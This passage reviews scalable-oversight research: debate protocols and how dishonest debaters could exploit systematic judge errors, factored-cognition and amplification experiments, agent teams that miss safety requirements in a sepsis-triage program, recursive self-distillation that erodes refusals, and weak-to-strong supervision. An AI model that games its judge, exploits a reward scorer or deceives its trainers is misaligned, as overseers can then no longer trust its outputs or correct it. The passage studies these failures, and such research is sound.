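However, the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, as in 2018. Bob has to find the one wrong operation in whatever Alice has written, and both must already have played the underlying debate perfectly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. A bit is also much smaller than a statement in English, and a person who reads one sentence from the middle of an unfamiliar argument may need to read much of the rest to understand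 it.

### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs assume that human judgement is reliable. The versions for limited debaters model it as an oracle, which returns the correct answer to any question it is given. People make mistakes, and some protocols tolerate those mistakes better than others.

Repetition can correct for a judge's occasional random mistakes. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, there are 190 debates with which Bob could catch a lying Alice, and an honest Alice has to survive all of them. She is certain to do so with a perfect judge, but if the judge gets 1% of questions wrong at random, she survives all 190 only about 15% of the time. Putting each final question to several people and taking the majority answer would solve most of this problem.

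Systematic mistakes are worse, because a debater can aim for them. A recursive debate reduces a huge question to one small question for the judge, and the debaters influence which one. A dishonest Alice can look for an argument in which every false branch ends in a question that people reliably get wrong. The honest side may then do everything right and lose every time, even if the judge is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make this case in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), writing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that what matters is how well the judge does on the worst claims a debater can reach.

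There is good reason to expect errors of this kind. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) adds that people's values are plural and contested. When a question depends on those values, it isn't clear whose answer the oracle should return. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

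One response is to allow for the errors in the rules of the debate. A 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Bob may therefore overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives any errors within that limit.

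The difficulty is which set of questions the fraction is measured over. People might be wrong on one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could send them almost only those questions. The post acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it. A reader objected in the comments that all the questions bearing on a narrow topic may together make up less than ε of the total, in which case Bob can overrule every one of them and Alice can prove nothing about that topic. ε is also hard to measure without an answer key. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could give a partial estimate, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

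Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest juries instead. Irving and colleagues had already proposed a majority vote among randomly chosen judges in 2018, as a remedy for people who believe what they want to hear. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a jury of three is right almost 90% of the time. But if a debater finds a claim that 70% of people misjudge, a single randomly chosen judge gets it wrong 70% of the time, a jury of three gets it wrong 78% of the time, and larger juries get it wrong even more often.

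A jury helps only if its members don't share the same error, so Voudouris, Witte and Akata ask for diverse juries. They predict that a majority vote among judges with the same bias will preserve it. They leave open how to weigh the judges' confidence, how diverse a jury has to be, whether its members should discuss the case before voting, and whether it should include both people and AIs. Carro and colleagues have since tested several kinds of jury, but their debaters argued for assigned statements. The worst case, in which debaters look for claims that will fool the jury, remains untested.

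### A guarantee without training

This work deals mainly with two of the five parts of the 2018 proposal, the structure and the guarantee. The structure is still that of debate, with two opponents following one path through a large tree, but their roles now differ. In the newer protocols, Bob only tests Alice's answer and no longer defends a rival one, so these protocols are forms of proposer-critic debate. The two latest protocols are also closer to amplification, because every round begins with Alice splitting a question into subquestions.

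The guarantee is in some ways better than it was in 2018, because it now covers debaters with realistic computing power, provided that they can argue robustly and that people judge the final questions correctly. But it still depends on reliable judgement. The equations represent human judgement with a symbol that could stand for a careful person, a jury or a language model, and the proofs apply to any of these that is reliable enough.

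The theorems describe what debaters would do at an equilibrium, but none of them shows that training a neural network on these rewards would reach one. Researchers have since tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate. For the newest protocol, the expectation that a dominant strategy will be easier to learn remains untested, because Li and colleagues did not train any models.

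## Experiments that split hard tasks into smaller ones

Amplification depends on splitting questions well, even more than the newest debate protocols do. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a worker with little time and context could do each part of a hard task, and that an answer built from trustworthy parts would also be trustworthy. Their experiments used puzzles, with an algorithm in place of the person, and tested neither idea. The first tests on more realistic tasks used people because no machine at the time could do the work.

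### Ought's experiments with people

Ought, a nonprofit research organization, studied the idea under the name factored cognition. The hypothesis is that people can do complex intellectual work by repeatedly dividing it into pieces, each of which someone can do without knowing about the rest. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen it should be able to do one of the pieces, perhaps without realizing that the piece concerns physics.

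*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020) describes an early experiment in which programmers worked in relay. In the autumn of 2018, 103 volunteers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that require some insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes and then passed the code and notes to someone new. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle started, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

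The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. One player later recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. They made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans drew only a weak conclusion, because the players were inexperienced and 15 of the 40 chains had five people or fewer. Unlike in amplification, each player in the relay could also see the original problem and everything done so far.

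Ought (2018) was meanwhile building Mosaic, a web app for answering questions recursively, in which each user saw only one subquestion in the tree. At first, users split up tasks in order to complete them. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the job of judging answers, which it called factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Checking a Sudoku is easier than solving one, and splitting any interesting task had led to extremely large trees. A verdict on which of two answers is better can also serve as a reward in training, whereas a demonstration is an incomplete guide for an AI that cannot copy it exactly.

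In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts had the whole review. One answered honestly and the other tried to pass off a wrong answer, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question produced two rival answers, and another judge with the same reading limit had to choose between them and could ask more questions first.

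By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. The staff had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of the tricks they found were useful only for music reviews under those rules. The trees of subquestions were also still too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore one branch and conceded the rest to each other. Debate saves work the same way, so this experiment on factored cognition had come to resemble debate.

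Ought (2020) reported a more controlled test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, and built a small tree of subclaims and quotations to support the claim. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who never saw the review assessed single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim. If any step looked invalid, the claim counted as false.

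Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With trees two levels deep, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and two other rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the outcome depended heavily on the choice of rule.

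People made these mistakes because they lacked context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats" to insult immature adults. Anyone who read the full review could tell the claim was false, because one character was a college graduate, but the clues were scattered through the text and no short quotation could rebut it. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, because a critic may spend two paragraphs making a film sound good without writing any sentence that says so.

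Ought planned deeper trees and longer texts, but this seems to have been its last published experiment of the kind. The experiments with people stopped without settling the hypothesis. Ought had always meant to automate the participants' work, and had used people because machines could not yet do open-ended reasoning. By 2022 machines could do some of it. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"* (2022) announced an update on language models that split up the work of assessing evidence from randomized trials, and Ought was building the method into Elicit, its AI research assistant. When someone asked whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, Ought's chief operating officer, Jungwon Byun, was not sure.

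### Summarizing whole novels

OpenAI tried the idea on a much larger scale. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarize novels far longer than it could read at once. A program cuts the book into sections, and the model summarizes each one. It then summarizes groups of these summaries, repeating this until one summary covers the whole book. At each level, its input also includes summaries of what came earlier, so that it can identify the characters.

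People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and those comparisons were used to compute a reward for reinforcement learning. To judge a summary of many chapters, a person read the model's summaries of those chapters instead of the chapters. The judge therefore depended on the model's earlier work, much as a person in amplification depends on copies of the AI.

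For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to have been in GPT-3's training text. Two people read each book and rated the model's summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6, about the average for human summaries, roughly 5% of the time, and 5 about 15% of the time. Most of its summaries were clearly worse than a person's, and many read like a list of events. The method is prone to this because the model summarizes each chapter without the later ones. If a letter burned in chapter 2 explains a murder in chapter 30, the model may leave the letter out of its summary of chapter 2, and no later summary can restore it.

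Wu and colleagues described their work as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. It kept the tree of subtasks, the copies of the model that do them, and humans as the source of judgement. But nobody had to think of good subquestions, because a program could cut any book into sections. It also left out the final distillation, so the model had to work through the whole tree for every new book.

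### Checking the steps of an argument

Researchers could easily prompt language models to split up a question, but a good split did not ensure a correct answer. Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 questions that required combining two facts. Even when the model could give both facts, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time, and larger versions still had this problem. Prompting the model to write and answer its own follow-up questions helped. At Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, much as Mosaic's users had. The written reasoning then reflected more faithfully how the model reached its answer, but accuracy fell somewhat.

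Others had people supervise reasoning one step at a time. Ought argued for this in a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one model to score steps and another to score solutions by their final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts. The model that scored steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the other model.

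Labeling each step kept an important feature of amplification, because people judged only pieces small enough for them to assess. But the model wrote the steps, so no person decided how to divide the problem. Automatic checks partly replaced step-by-step labels soon afterward. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it had tried rewarding individual steps and given up, because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and the model could easily exploit the scorer's mistakes.

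### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted from the start that Christiano's proposal could be made to work as a whole. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argues that Christiano could answer each objection separately, but each answer would make some other difficulty worse.

The size of the parts is a good example. Yudkowsky could not see how a large number of workers, each with little time and insight, would reach a deep understanding together unless they were in effect running the code of a powerful AI that none of them understood. A million clerks with a rulebook could run any program by hand, and their good intentions would be no evidence that the program was safe. Larger parts avoid this problem, but then each worker needs more ability and context, and someone has to make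 an AI that can safely imitate such a worker.

Christiano replied that the argument did not assume that a system made of aligned pieces must be aligned. In his view, dangerous behavior comes from particular pressures in a system, such as training that rewards a harmful result. The plan was to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This is a better argument than the one about trustworthy parts, but it depends on the method of combination, which somebody would have to check. Christiano also took the difficulty about size seriously. *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which invited arguments against the approach, begins its list of possibly fatal obstacles with parts of thinking that are too big to learn safely from a person and cannot be split safely.

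Christiano and his critics also disagreed about distillation. In Christiano's plan, each new AI is only slightly more capable than the team that oversees it, so the AI in training always has an aligned overseer that is almost as capable. Critics answer that this assumes the first step has succeeded. They argue that even a weak imitation of a person may require a powerful learning process, which could produce an AI with aims of its own.

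In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the other assumption behind amplification, that people can split hard problems at all. Wentworth argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees has seen how badly people do this. Factories and markets divide some kinds of work very well, but amplification has to divide nearly every problem it is given, and a single part that can't be divided could make the answer wrong.

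Defenders replied that companies suffer from rivalry and expensive labor, while the copies in HCH share the same goals and cost nothing. Wentworth answered that small startups whose staff want the same thing still have trouble coordinating, because people struggle to know what matters to someone else's part of the job. A huge tree also creates a new danger that persuasive but untrue messages from some workers far down will move up, because each level tends to pass on the most persuasive ones, even if everybody means well.

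Ought's experiments support Wentworth's view of how people cope with little context, but they cannot refute the hypothesis behind amplification, because a tree of 22 people may fail at a task that a tree of millions would complete. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test. Success on a small scale would be strong evidence for it, but failure can always be attributed to the size of the tree. Anyone who wants to rely on amplification for safety would need positive evidence, and the experiments with people did not provide much.

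*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives a simple example of harmless subtasks that combine to produce a bad result. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits several people. The subtasks are asking a person for their favorite restaurants, finding a restaurant that everybody likes, and booking a table. If the AI books a table at every restaurant that anybody mentions and only then looks for one they have in common, it leaves unwanted reservations.

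Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposal derives from amplification. A reasoning model splits a task into parts that an AI of roughly human ability can solve and judge, then combines the results. An automatic check scores the finished answer. They use a model to split the tasks because people would find it hard to split very complex ones. This choice requires them to assume that a model rewarded for good parts will learn to combine them well. They think this is likely to hold to some extent, but present no experiment that tests it.

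### Reasoning models and teams of agents

Two common practices today look a lot like the 2018 loop. The first is training reasoning models, which write out a long line of thought before they answer, often breaking the problem into smaller ones. During training, a model tries each problem many times and an automatic check finds the correct attempts. According to its report on R1, DeepSeek then collected good attempts and trained the original base model on them. A slow process of many attempts thus produced examples for a model that could succeed more often in a single attempt, much like amplification followed by distillation.

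The other practice is for one AI agent to hand parts of a job to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical arrangement for writing software. A manager agent reads the task, divides it into eight modules, and gives one to each of eight coders. All nine run on the same language model, but they share no memory and communicate only through instructions and files.

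| | The 2018 loop | Reasoning models such as R1 | The team in Srinivasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | a person, or a model of the person's choices | the model, in its own line of thought | the manager agent |
| Who does the parts | copies of the AI in training | the same model, one after another | eight copies of a finished model |
| Who combines them | the person, or a model of the person | the model | the agents, in shared files |
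| What the AI learns from | the combined answers | attempts that passed a check | nothing, since there is no training |
| Who helps in the next round | the improved AI | the improved AI | no next round |
| Where judgement comes from | the person's choices | an answer key or other check | the model's earlier training and its instructions |

In the 2018 design, a person was the only source of the AI's goals, but both newer columns leave that person out. A reasoning model doesn't need a person when its success can be checked against an answer key. It can also divide up a task that has no answer key, such as designing a transit system, but someone still has to decide whether a faster commute is worth the disruption. If the model decides, nothing in this kind of training shows whether people would agree.

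### What repeated distillation does to behavior

Amplification also depends on good behavior surviving as each AI in a series learns from the one before it. Two papers from 2026 report tests of this with language models, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that repeatedly training models on earlier models' outputs usually doesn't strengthen a trait. They gave a model a trait, such as flattery, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and had it answer everyday questions. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had that copy write new ones, and so on. The trait mostly stayed the same or faded. In a version that used free-form documents instead of answers, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also fragile, and in one case the trait grew with 24 starting examples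 but faded with 26.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, by contrast, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) report a severe failure. They took models that refused 20 harmful requests and added a harmless remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", to each request. They then trained each model to answer without the remark as it would have answered with it, and repeated the process many times, each time starting from the updated model. On a separate test of harmful requests, the compliance rate of a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 31% to 97%. When the remark was "Do not help with my request", compliance did not rise in this way.

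The main difference is what passes from one round to the next. Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each time, so only the text carried over, and copying text loses some of the trait. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept updating one model. They suspect that the remark slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where much of a model's habit of refusing seems to lie, and that each round adds to the change.

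Roe and colleagues got a similar result when they changed their method to train a single model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model. Traits now grew reliably across rounds, but the growth almost disappeared when each round started from the original model instead. In both papers, then, a small push in one direction can build up if training continues on the same model. Restarting from the original model is an obvious remedy to try on self-distillation as well.

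Amplification resembles the dangerous case more closely because its AI keeps learning throughout and learns to do alone what it could do with a person and several helpers. The person might keep the AI behaving well by noticing when its answers go wrong, a check that the word "Excellent" could not provide. But these results are evidence that the loop does not preserve good behavior by itself, even when every initial answer is safe.

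There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported results from the stage of training with the highest compliance on a set of validation questions, leaving out stages where the model produced nonsense. They also trained on very few requests. Training on random harmless requests instead did not produce the failure, although training on harmless requests selected to produce it did. Compliance increased more in larger models, up to the largest they tried, with 32 billion parameters, which is a bad sign for a method intended for very capable AI.

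### What division among agents does to behavior

The software teams are a more direct test of whether a team of trustworthy agents is itself trustworthy. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching that many would have cost about $1,445 per patient even with a perfect program, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

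Teams of agents often made worse choices than a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and close to zero with two weaker ones. But more capable models did not consistently have larger gaps. In recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

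On the sepsis task, the gap arose mostly because nobody took responsibility for the complete program. Agents in teams were less likely to run it on real data, less likely to notice that it would let patients die, and less likely to fix the problem if they did. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

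Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. Teams organized this way did almost as well as the single agent on most models.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the standard of good behavior was what a single agent would have done. Within those limits, the result is evidence against the simple version of the assumption behind amplification, because the whole system behaved worse than the single agent even though its parts were the same model and so equally trustworthy. The result fits Christiano's more careful version, in which success depends on how the parts are combined. However, the remedy worked because one coder could test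 the entire program and understand what was wrong with it. Amplification is meant for tasks that no single worker can understand as a whole, so nobody could do that coder's job.

### Descent or convergence

Documents show that some of this work grew directly out of amplification. Ought designed its experiments to test the assumption behind amplification, Wu and colleagues presented book summarization as a form of it, and Mai and colleagues say it inspired their proposal.

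The resemblance between reasoning models and amplification looks more like convergence than influence. Christiano and colleagues compared amplification to AlphaZero, and DeepSeek's report cites AlphaZero as the inspiration for a search method that the company tried and dropped. Both lines of work borrowed from game-playing AI, which is enough to explain the resemblance. The evidence is thinner for OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, because Mai and colleagues note that its exact mechanisms are unknown. OpenAI had employed the people who invented amplification, so some influence is possible, but that alone does not establish it.

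Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace self-distillation to earlier work on teaching a model to behave as if it had read some extra text. Srinivasan and colleagues connect agent teams with research on multi-agent systems and on failures in human organizations, including the *Challenger* disaster. Neither paper cites the 2018 amplification paper. Agent teams share little more with amplification than the word "decomposition", since managers divided work among subordinates long before anyone proposed to train an AI that way.

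## Experiments in which a weak model supervises a strong one

People need scalable oversight most on questions that nobody can answer reliably, but there nobody can tell whether a method worked. Ought got around this by hiding the film review from the judges but not from the experimenters, who could then tell when the judges were wrong. A more general version of this trick let researchers measure the 2018 problem using the models they already had.

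### Sandwiching

Cotra (2021) proposed the general version, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI is better than typical people but worse than experts. The typical people try to get reliable work out of the AI without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a superhuman AI, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

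Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from more medical research than any one doctor could read, along with a lot of debunked research and social media posts. The challenge was to get it to give only sound advice when nobody involved had medical training or was allowed to look anything up.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test, which was run at Anthropic. To simplify the test, the researchers let participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and used answer keys in place of the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. Each person answered 100 questions with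 the model's help and a different 100 without it.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned how to question the model. On the exam questions, they asked about each answer choice separately and reset the conversation each time, so that the model could not just stay consistent with its earlier answers. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

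People working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone. Amplification depends on this kind of gain, but each person had only one helper, and nobody trained a model on the improved answers.

The participants were much worse at knowing when they were right. On 84 of the exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Some participants had accepted the model's confident but false claims. They also saw the correct answer after each question. That would not be possible with a real superhuman AI, and it removed one of the hardest parts of the problem, deciding when a method is reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues recruited only five people per task and dropped one from each group because those two beat the model unaided, scoring 84% and 89%. The sandwiching design required participants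 who did worse than the model, but dropping these two also made it harder to see cases where the model's help was useless.

Sandwiching stops working once AI overtakes the experts, because there will be nobody left to pay for better labels. Jan Leike, who worked on several of OpenAI's oversight experiments, made this point in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Leike suggested deliberately adding a flaw to an answer. The altered version is almost certainly worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was, so researchers can test whether a supervisor prefers the original. But it is hard to invent flaws that resemble the ones a model would produce by itself.

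### Replacing the person with a smaller model

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, went a step further and took people out of the experiment. If the worry is that people will have to supervise AI more capable than they are, a small model supervising a large one has the same problem today. Their experiments at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. It got some wrong, so these are "weak labels".
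2. They trained a large model, the "strong student", on the weak labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the "ceiling", an estimate of what the large model can do.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In one of their smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that named 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. A newer vision model reached 74.9% after training on correct labels and 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels. It recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 42%. Another model reached 63.7% after training on correct labels and 60.7% after training on AlexNet's, a PGR of 58%. The less accurate model has the higher PGR because PGR measures how much of a model's ability the training brought out, rather than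 its accuracy.

The student can achieve a PGR above zero even though nobody tells it which labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because it already has most of the ability it needs. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. The labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use, and labels with mistakes may be good enough for that.

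The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense, students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, but they recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

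The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies people had preferred. It was the closest to how companies train chatbots, because the reward model in RLHF does the same job. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on this task and almost never more than 20%. Leike called this some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because people will eventually be weak supervisors too. Leike added that this was reasoning by analogy, since people are not small language models.

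Burns and colleagues then tried to help the student disagree with its supervisor. Their "confidence loss" changes what the student learns from. Instead of the weak label alone, the target is a mixture of the weak label and the student's own answer, rounded to a plain yes or no:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's rounded answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% chance that a statement is true and the student gives 20%, which rounds to 0, or "no". Ordinary training would move the student toward 70%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 17.5%, so the student becomes slightly more confident that the statement is false, even though the supervisor rated it as probably true. The weight α rises from zero during the first fifth of training, so the target starts as the supervisor's label and shifts toward the student's own rounded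 prediction.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it had little effect or did some harm. Setting the threshold for rounding requires knowing roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", so the method suits classification and not open-ended work.

For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models in which each one labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger one. This worked better than having the weakest model label puzzles for the strongest directly. The same method improved the language tasks only slightly and the reward models not at all. For reward models, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, added 10 to 20 points of PGR.

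These scores come from 2023 models answering fairly simple questions, so they don't show how much of the gap today's models would recover. The experimental design has remained more useful, and researchers now also use PGR to score training by debate, which recovered 45% of the gap in one experiment.

### How this differs from amplification

Weak-to-strong training is easy to confuse with amplification because in both, a model learns from answers that a less capable party helped produce. Amplification strengthens the supervisor by giving the person helpers. Weak-to-strong training instead uses an unaided person's ratings, which are often wrong, in the hope that the model will learn what the person was trying to rate.

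A model that copies its supervisor perfectly succeeds in amplification, because the supervisor's answers are better than its own. The same model would fail in weak-to-strong training, where reproducing every label, mistakes included, gives a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues regarded scalable oversight, which would improve the labels, as complementary to generalization, which would take the model beyond what the labels could teach it.

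### Whether the student copies its supervisor's mistakes

A sufficiently capable student could learn to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. With unlimited training data, the ordinary method should produce this result, because training rewards predicting the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues found signs that students were copying their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have agreed with some wrong answers.

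Larger students, however, copied fewer of their weak supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, even though a larger model should fit any pattern more easily. This is good news only if large models will also have trouble imitating people's mistakes. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and very little output from small classifiers, so they are probably much better at predicting human mistakes than those of the small supervisors in these experiments.

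The kind of errors in the labels matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors were random, the student did far better than its labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When the student could easily reproduce the supervisor's reasoning, it hardly improved on the supervisor. The proofs about debate are also weakest when errors are systematic.

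The most extreme test added a sentence to each question giving the weak model's verdict and asking for the student's opinion, so that the student could easily copy the verdict. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to under 5% with the confidence loss. A real superhuman model would not be given the supervisor's answer, but it might predict it almost perfectly. These experiments therefore do not rule out the objection, and the test closest to the feared situation supports it.

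### Where the analogy fails

Burns and colleagues named two main ways in which their set-up differs from the real problem: imitation is easy, and GPT-4's training text probably included questions much like the test questions, with good human answers. A superhuman model's most important abilities might never have appeared in any text, and could be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses the second difference, because its students had learned from pictures without labels and still recovered 42% to 58% of the gap. But people are good at naming the object in a photograph, so the experiment does not show that weak labels can bring out an ability that no person has.

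They also listed the assumptions behind any plan to use the method for safety, and warned that these were not necessarily true. The first is that a model trained only to predict text has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its trainers. The second is that concepts such as honesty are natural enough to a superhuman model that weak labels can pick them out. The third is that moderately superhuman models would be enough to automate alignment research, so the method might only have to bridge a gap of about 10,000 times in computing power.

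Burns and colleagues also left testing for reward hacking to later work. They measured how accurately a reward model predicted human preferences, but did not then train a chatbot against that reward model. A student that recovers 80% of the gap on a fixed test may still have errors that another model could learn to exploit.

### What later studies found

Two theoretical papers have since explained why longer training can hurt. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves limits on the student's error that depend on its weak teacher's quality, and concludes that the student should not train for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, so a student that always agrees with its teacher has no guaranteed gain. Oh and colleagues (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyzed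 a simpler model of learning and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early on, but overtraining can then make it worse.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that discarding labels that look wrong can make the student worse at hard problems, because the remaining questions may be poorer training material. Its method improves both the labels and the questions, and it raised the PGR of some models to 100% on mathematics. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* extends the approach from single answers to tasks with many steps. The student learns from a weaker agent's failed attempts as well as its successes.

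Plain imitation of a weaker teacher can make a strong student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They trained it to match, word by word, a smaller model that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning, and the student's score fell to about 50%.

They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. At each point in the student's own solutions, they compared how likely the teacher was to write a given word before and after its training. If training had raised the chance of the word "check" from 2% to 6%, the student received a reward of log 3 for writing it there. It received a negative reward for words that had become less likely, and a penalty kept it from drifting too far from where it started. The same student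 rose to 63.1%, and a stronger one rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that students beat the supervisors they imitate. The results probably differ because Burns and colleagues started with models that had not yet been trained for the task, so even poor labels could bring out a lot of unused ability. Yet even in their chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without that training. PGR does not measure this drop because it compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before training.

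Feng and colleagues mainly wanted to save computing power, and their teacher model was trained on problems with known answers. Their method reduces the computation needed to reuse a reliable signal, but it does not provide one where people have none.

### Weak models as critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that pointing out something to check may be easier than labeling an answer, which requires judging whether it is right. The strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment can suggest that a condition is missing or that the answer should cover a boundary case, and it doesn't have to locate the error.

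On 60 competition math problems, the strong model solved 72% alone and 75%, or two more problems, with a critic that could solve only 40% itself. On a test of following detailed instructions, it improved much more, from 62% to 72%.

Some of that improvement may have come from the second attempt rather than the critic. Jin and colleagues did not report how well the strong model does when it revises without a critique. They did reuse critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, where these existed. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following problem, the model succeeded at least once on 78% of the problems on its own, 91% with ordinary critiques and 88% with the harmful ones. But on graduate-level science questions the harmful critiques eliminated the benefit, so the content of the critiques clearly mattered there.

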